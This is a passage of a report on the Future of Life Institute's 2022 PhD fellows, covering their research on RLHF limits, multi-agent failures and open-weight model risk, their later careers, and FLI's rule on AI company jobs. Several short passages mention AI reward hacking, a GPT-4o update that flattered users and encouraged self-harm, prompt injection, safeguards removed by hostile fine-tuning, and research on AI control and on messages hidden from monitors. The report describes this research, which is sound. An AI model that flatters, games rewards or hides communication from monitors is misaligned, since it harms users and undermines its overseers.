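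In a simulated road junction, the researchers trained the method on demonstrations of left and right turns, then tested it on driving straight ahead. It stayed safe but needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the method could find no acceptable way to drive, the car stopped before the junction. Cars controlled by inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique that infers the demonstrators' goals, usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

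The demonstrations were computer-generated, and someone had to choose the features. Choosing them is feasible for a road junction, but nobody has a list of features that covers every serious harm a general-purpose chatbot could cause, so the proof does not yet apply to the systems that FLI worries about most.

### The limits of human feedback

Chatbot developers have mostly relied on people's judgements instead, through RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reviewed what can go wrong with it. Casper and Xander Davies were joint first authors, and Anwar and Chen were among the other 30.

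The survey sorts problems by the stage of RLHF at which they arise: collecting human feedback, training the reward model, and training the final model (the "policy"). A few more arise from training the reward model and policy together. It classes a problem as tractable if better methods within RLHF could address it, and as fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF.

| Source of the problem | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
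|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | People can't reliably judge very difficult work |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Optimising an imperfect measure leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | A model can pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations |
| Joint training | 2 | 0 | None |

One fundamental problem is that simple feedback loses information. Raters usually see two answers and pick the better one. Suppose they always value answer type A at 1. They value type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits and value it at 0 in the other 60%. A wins most comparisons, although B's average value is 4. Numerical scores would preserve the difference, but people find them harder to give and use them inconsistently.

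The paper acknowledges that its "fundamental" and "tractable" problems are not sharply separated. It lists the impossibility of representing a diverse society with one reward function as fundamental, but an appendix notes that this is a limit of AI alignment in general. It lists models' vulnerability to deliberate attack as tractable, but acknowledges that attempts to guarantee robustness have failed in practice.

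The survey's account of fundamental problems has held up well. It warned that training on human approval can reward flattery. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Withdrawing the update removed one bad version, but any training that rewards approval still creates an incentive to flatter. Reward hacking has also appeared well outside RLHF, including in the 2026 experiments with agents that repeatedly optimise code. Replacing human raters with automatic scores therefore doesn't solve it, and the survey's definition of "fundamental" may be too narrow in this case.

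The tractable category looks more optimistic than it should, because a problem counts as tractable if a solution could fit within RLHF, even if nobody is close to finding one. In the abstract of an April 2026 talk, *Making Robust AI Safeguards Run Deep*, Casper (2026) still described closed models as "persistently vulnerable" to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads.

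### An agenda of more than 200 questions

The following year, Anwar led a much broader review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a graduate thesis. Jenner and Casper are listed as major contributors, and Pan is also an author, so half of the 2022 class worked on it. Seven challenges concern the scientific understanding of language models, six concern how developers build and deploy them, and five concern their place in society. The review is mainly for researchers looking for a problem to work on, and it favours problems that were already concrete over speculative ones.

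One of the 18 challenges is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. Question 57 is how to measure and reduce correlated failures among agents. Training a large model is expensive, so many agents run on the same few models and may share the same weaknesses. Suppose three agents check every payment for fraud and each misses 1% of frauds. One fraud in a million gets past all three if their errors are independent, but one in a hundred does if they run on the same model and always make the same mistakes.

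Anwar and colleagues suggested making the agents more diverse, perhaps by giving them different personalities or ethical principles in their prompts, or by further training (fine-tuning) that rewards variety. They left open whether any of this would be enough.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026) shows how strong the effect can be. In its experiment, identical agents had to divide themselves between options to complete jobs. When they all saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the same option in all 24 runs. Identical input gave each agent nearly the same probability of making each choice, which was enough to explain the average loss of completed work without any need for collusion. The researchers also tried a simpler source of diversity than those in the agenda, giving each agent a private number and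 telling those with a number below 0.22 to take the other option.

Other researchers have tested the wider claim about groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) traces much of the unsafe behaviour of agent teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent checks less and ignores or deflects more problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped. *Worse Together* (2026) finds that, across 77 scenarios, outcomes are worse when agents serving different users compete for a shared resource than when a single agent coordinates for everyone. Both results support the agenda's decision to treat group safety as a separate problem, though neither proves that the agenda led to the later work. Jin's fishing simulation, which appeared the same month as the agenda, belongs to the same line of research.

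### Casper and open-weight models

Casper's recent work is on how to manage the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Governments and companies face the same question. He was the first author of the 2026 paper on open-weight risk, which has 22 authors from universities, companies, non-profits and the UK AI Security Institute. They set out 16 technical problems that bear directly on decisions about when to release a model, and leave legal and policy measures to others.

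Their argument starts from the control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The company behind a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Users of an open-weight model can switch off the filters and train away the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had more than 3 million downloads a month when the authors wrote. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that someone had explicitly altered to lack safeguards.

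The safeguards that remain useful are those built into the weights, along with better testing and tracking. The most promising safeguard may be removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it threw out many harmless documents. A model trained this way could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training are weaker. In independent tests, the best withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and an attacker may be able to run thousands of steps in minutes for tens of dollars.

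Casper and colleagues also checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language model families from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with tests of harmful fine-tuning, and none of the ten mentioned training against tampering, releasing the model in stages or tracking modified copies. Developers may have done some of this without reporting it, so the figures are a better measure of disclosure than of safety.

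Anyone arguing for restrictions on open weights has to account for their benefits. Open weights let people study and adapt advanced AI without a company's permission, and they spread control over it more widely. Independent researchers have used the open weights of DeepSeek-R1 to do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The fellows have benefited too. Jenner's team could study Leela's internals because its network was public, and Treutlein's co-authors built their public copy of the audit model on Llama. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise credits open weights with enabling research and widening access, but warns that developers can't recall them. Elizabeth Seger, one of Casper's co-authors, argued in a podcast interview (Hear This Idea, *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*) that open release is a net benefit in the vast majority of cases, though there may be exceptions.

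Casper and colleagues accept most of this. They expect a good future to include both open and closed models, and argue that better safeguards would protect open release from a backlash after a serious incident. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes a similar case and adds that society needs clear thresholds for which models developers may release openly.

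The harder objection is that closed models can also help criminals, so open weights should be judged by how much danger they add. Casper and colleagues say this is still unclear. Their evidence that attackers can strip out safeguards is strong, but it doesn't show how much extra harm would follow. It makes a good case for testing models against tampering and releasing them in stages, but a weaker one for a general ban.

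## Where the fellows went, and FLI's later rule on AI company jobs

All four fellows who studied at UC Berkeley went on to work for AI companies. Jones and Treutlein joined Anthropic, Jenner joined Google DeepMind, and Pan joined xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Casper and Jin became assistant professors. Anwar was finishing his doctorate in spring 2026, and Chen's current position is unclear.

| Fellow | Latest confirmed position | Date | Doctorate |
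|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | PhD student, University of Cambridge | April 2026 | In final year |
| Stephen Casper | Assistant professor, Harvard Kennedy School | December 2026 | Completed at MIT |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | Researcher, ETH Zurich | 2023 | Unknown |
| Erik Jenner | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Joined February 2025 | Completion not confirmed |
| Zhijing Jin | Assistant professor, University of Toronto | October 2026 | Almost certainly complete, given her post |
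| Erik Jones | Researcher, Anthropic | April 2025 | Completion not confirmed |
| Alexander Pan | Safety researcher, xAI | March 2026 | Close to finishing |
| Johannes Treutlein | Researcher, Anthropic | Joined in 2024 | Completion not confirmed |

### Companies and universities

At least three of the four company researchers took safety jobs. Jenner is on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team, according to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He has worked there on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. MATS lists Treutlein's field at Anthropic as alignment stress-testing. Pan describes his job at xAI as "safety" and is interested in monitoring AI agents. The Singapore Conference on AI listed Jones as an Anthropic researcher in April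 2025 without naming his team, but his study of rare model behaviours suggests he works on safety too.

Treutlein, Jenner and Jones all joined these companies within three years of winning the fellowship, which offers five years of funding. It is unclear whether they finished their doctorates early, paused them or gave them up.

Casper, by contrast, has not worked for a big technology company and never will, according to his Harvard Kennedy School profile. He has also never agreed not to criticise an employer, which some companies ask of departing staff in a "non-disparagement agreement". After a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, he now works on AI safeguards, incidents and governance, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

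Jin runs a research group, the Jinesis AI Lab. Her interests now include how AI might help authoritarian governments, according to her FLI profile. She and Casper can supervise doctoral students, which few academics working on AI existential safety could do in 2021.

In April 2026, Anwar invited readers of his website to suggest what he should do after his PhD. He has recently written papers on how to keep a model's written reasoning readable to human monitors and how to detect messages that AI systems hide from those monitors. One of his co-authors is Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI.

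Chen's later career is the least documented of the group. FLI's profile still describes her as an incoming student, and her 2023 paper on learning safety limits gives her affiliation as ETH Zurich. FLI's October 2026 list of fellows also places her there, but it still places Jenner, Jones and Treutlein at Berkeley, so it is poor evidence of where any of the fellows work now.

### The employment condition

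FLI now discourages Buterin Fellows from taking AI company jobs like those the Berkeley fellows took. Anyone who accepts the fellowship must confirm that they know FLI considers such a move "a net negative for humanity", even if the job is on a safety team. They must also agree to give away half their pay if they take such a job.

The condition on the Future of Life Institute's fellowship page covers companies that are racing to build AGI or ASI (AI that matches people at most tasks, or far exceeds them) and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. A fellow who takes a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship must donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that the fellow and FLI agree on.

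Suppose a fellow completes the fellowship in June 2030 and joins one of these companies in January 2031. In this invented example, she earns $300,000 a year in salary and $200,000 a year in stock. She would donate $12,500 a month from her salary and $100,000 a year in stock, or $250,000 a year in total. Because the condition applies to pay before tax, what she keeps depends heavily on tax relief. At a flat tax rate of 35%, she would keep $162,500 a year if the whole donation were deductible and $75,000 if none of it were. If she waited until July 2032 to take the job, she would not have to donate anything.

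The rule sets a deadline for taking the job but no date when the donations stop, so on a literal reading a fellow would have to donate for as long as she stayed. It also doesn't define "completing" the fellowship for someone who leaves a PhD early to join a company.

FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest", but the condition only partly achieves this. A fellow who keeps half of her stock still gains when the company does well, and if she cares about the charity, she has a reason to want the donated half to rise in value too. The condition probably works better as a deterrent to taking a job at an AI company.

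FLI does not say when it introduced the condition. The terms Chen and Jin quoted in an October 2022 post encouraging people to apply for the 2023 class did not include it. Neither did the funding terms in *AI existential safety fellowships*, a call for applications due in November 2023. The condition was on FLI's page by August 2026, nine months after the last application round closed, so FLI most likely introduced it in 2024 or 2025. There is no evidence that it applied to the 2022 class or that the fellows' career moves prompted it, although all three companies they joined are on FLI's list.

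### Should safety researchers join AI companies?

FLI's two tests resemble a division that its co-founder Max Tegmark drew in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). He wrote that one camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, while the other opposes the race. He associated the first camp with voluntary commitments and the second with binding safety standards like those for medicines. He invited the heads of the leading US AI companies to sign a 2025 statement on superintelligence, but none did. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely.

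Tegmark's post is about policy and does not discuss safety jobs. Joe Rogero (2025), in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, argues directly against working at the AI companies. He says that they mainly produce research that makes AI more capable sooner, that none of them is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment, and that working for one therefore brings extinction closer. He always answers no when software engineers ask him whether to take such a job.

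Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, accepts much of this but still left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

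Carlsmith gave several reasons for going anyway. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can set an example in testing for danger, publish credible evidence of danger and support regulation. But he thinks the decision should depend on the effect of a person's own work rather than the company's overall effect, since someone can do good inside a harmful organisation. He also supports restraining AI development, but argues that a pause mainly buys time for safety research, which someone still has to do.

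The fellows' work gives some support to the argument for working inside AI companies. Jones and colleagues could test their forecasts on the base models behind Claude, and Treutlein's team could build its audit around Anthropic's own model and training data. Outsiders rarely get that access, but they can do a lot without it. Jenner's chess study used a public network, and Casper reviewed companies' safety documentation as an academic. None of these papers measured whether safety research also helps a company build more powerful models or win undeserved trust, which FLI and Rogero would need to show.

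Money is a more concrete problem. In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, one critic argued that someone who evaluates an AI system's safety should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation goes badly. An Anthropic employee replied that he hardly ever noticed his stock affecting his judgement. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the stock for now, partly so he could donate some of it and partly for his own security and freedom. He added that a cash salary can also bias people, since they may avoid making trouble for fear of losing it.

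One participant in that discussion, apparently also an Anthropic employee, had already made a legally binding pledge to give half of his stock to charity. FLI demands the same share, but he chose the commitment himself and his employer matches the donation. Carlsmith also worried that paying safety staff less than their colleagues could push researchers who care about money towards making models more capable. FLI's condition avoids this problem because it applies equally to both kinds of job. It could still deter a fellow from doing safety work at a company, and the company could then hire someone less concerned about safety.

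People also disagree about whether employees can speak freely. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish his other views on AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He conceded that social pressure and confidential information might still limit him. Tegmark reported that someone at a top company wanted to sign the 2025 statement but feared for their career. In the replies to Tegmark's post, an OpenAI employee who opposed the statement encouraged colleagues who agreed with it to sign, and did not expect them to suffer for it.

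Some insiders do speak out. Democracy Now! reported in July 2026 that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" advanced AI. Two months later, a researcher resigned from Anthropic after three years because he thought that it and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026). His resignation is consistent with both sides' arguments, since he learned about the company by working there but evidently did not think he could fix the problem by staying.

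Critics also reject Tegmark's division of people into two camps. One replied that people should seek global coordination and also invest in safety in case coordination fails, and that a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. Another response, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, calls the division counterproductive. Carlsmith doesn't fit it, since he supports the right kind of global ban on superintelligence and works for a company that FLI says is racing to build it.

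FLI's argument about conflicts of interest is stronger than its argument about overall harm. Valuable stock gives employees a reason to want the company to succeed, whatever their job. Whether an employee does more harm than good depends on the job and on who would otherwise do it, and FLI's fellowship page gives no evidence that the answer is the same for every safety role.

### Later classes and the 2026 pause

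The 2022 class is by far the largest, with eight of the 17 PhD fellows that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed in October 2026. The October list shows two fellows each for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and three for 2026. The August list had 15 names, with Yawen Duan in the 2023 class, but by October FLI had moved him to 2026, so the size of the 2023 class is uncertain. FLI does not explain why the later classes are smaller.

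FLI is not accepting applications for the PhD fellowship in autumn 2026. It says it is pausing to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and gives no date for reopening. According to FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page, the pause also covers the postdoctoral fellowship, which has the same employment condition. FLI does not connect the pause to the fellows' careers or to the dispute over company jobs.

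### How much the fellowship changed

FLI credits its fellows with "a deep and lasting impact", but its list of results is a poor measure of what they have done. Of the 15 papers on the list, 11 appear under Jin's lab. Casper has two more and shares a third with Chen and Anwar. The last is a survey of alignment research listed under Duan's name. The list names none of the four Berkeley fellows, so it leaves out the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, the chess study and the hidden-objective audit. It also leaves out Anwar's research agenda. The number of papers listed for each fellow probably depends more on who sent FLI an update than on who did the most research.

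The fellows' own acknowledgements are better evidence of where the money went. Anwar, Chen, Jenner and Jin each have a paper that credits FLI or the fellowship, Pan thanks FLI on his website, and Casper's April 2025 conference biography credits the fellowship with supporting his work. These credits show that FLI helped pay for the research, but not that the research needed FLI's money. Anwar, Chen, Jenner and Jin also received money from Open Philanthropy.

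At least six of the eight were still working on AI safety when they last described their work. This may not be because of the fellowship, since FLI only considered people who already planned to work on the subject. Other programmes may also have contributed to some of these careers. Treutlein took part in MATS in summer 2022, before he started his PhD, and credits it with introducing him to his mentor, Evan Hubinger. Both now work on safety at Anthropic, so MATS may have done more than the fellowship to lead Treutlein there.

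The moves to companies are also weak evidence of the fellowship's influence. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a sharp rise since 2022 in the number of AI researchers leaving universities for industry, especially young, widely cited ones. Several fellows fit that description. Berkeley is also close to many of the companies' offices, and its students might have joined them no matter who paid for their doctorates.

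The fellowship may have had effects beyond published papers. A reviewer of applications for one of its rounds argued in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute* that FLI's programme improves AI safety's academic reputation, makes the route into the field clearer and helps researchers far from the field's main centres meet. The reviewer also found most of the applications outstanding. If that was also true in 2022, many of the rejected applicants could probably have built similar careers without the award.

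Applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship would make the best comparison group. FLI could find out how many of them still got a PhD, stayed in AI safety or joined an AI company, and compare them with the fellows. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. With only eight fellows in the class, it could detect only a large difference.
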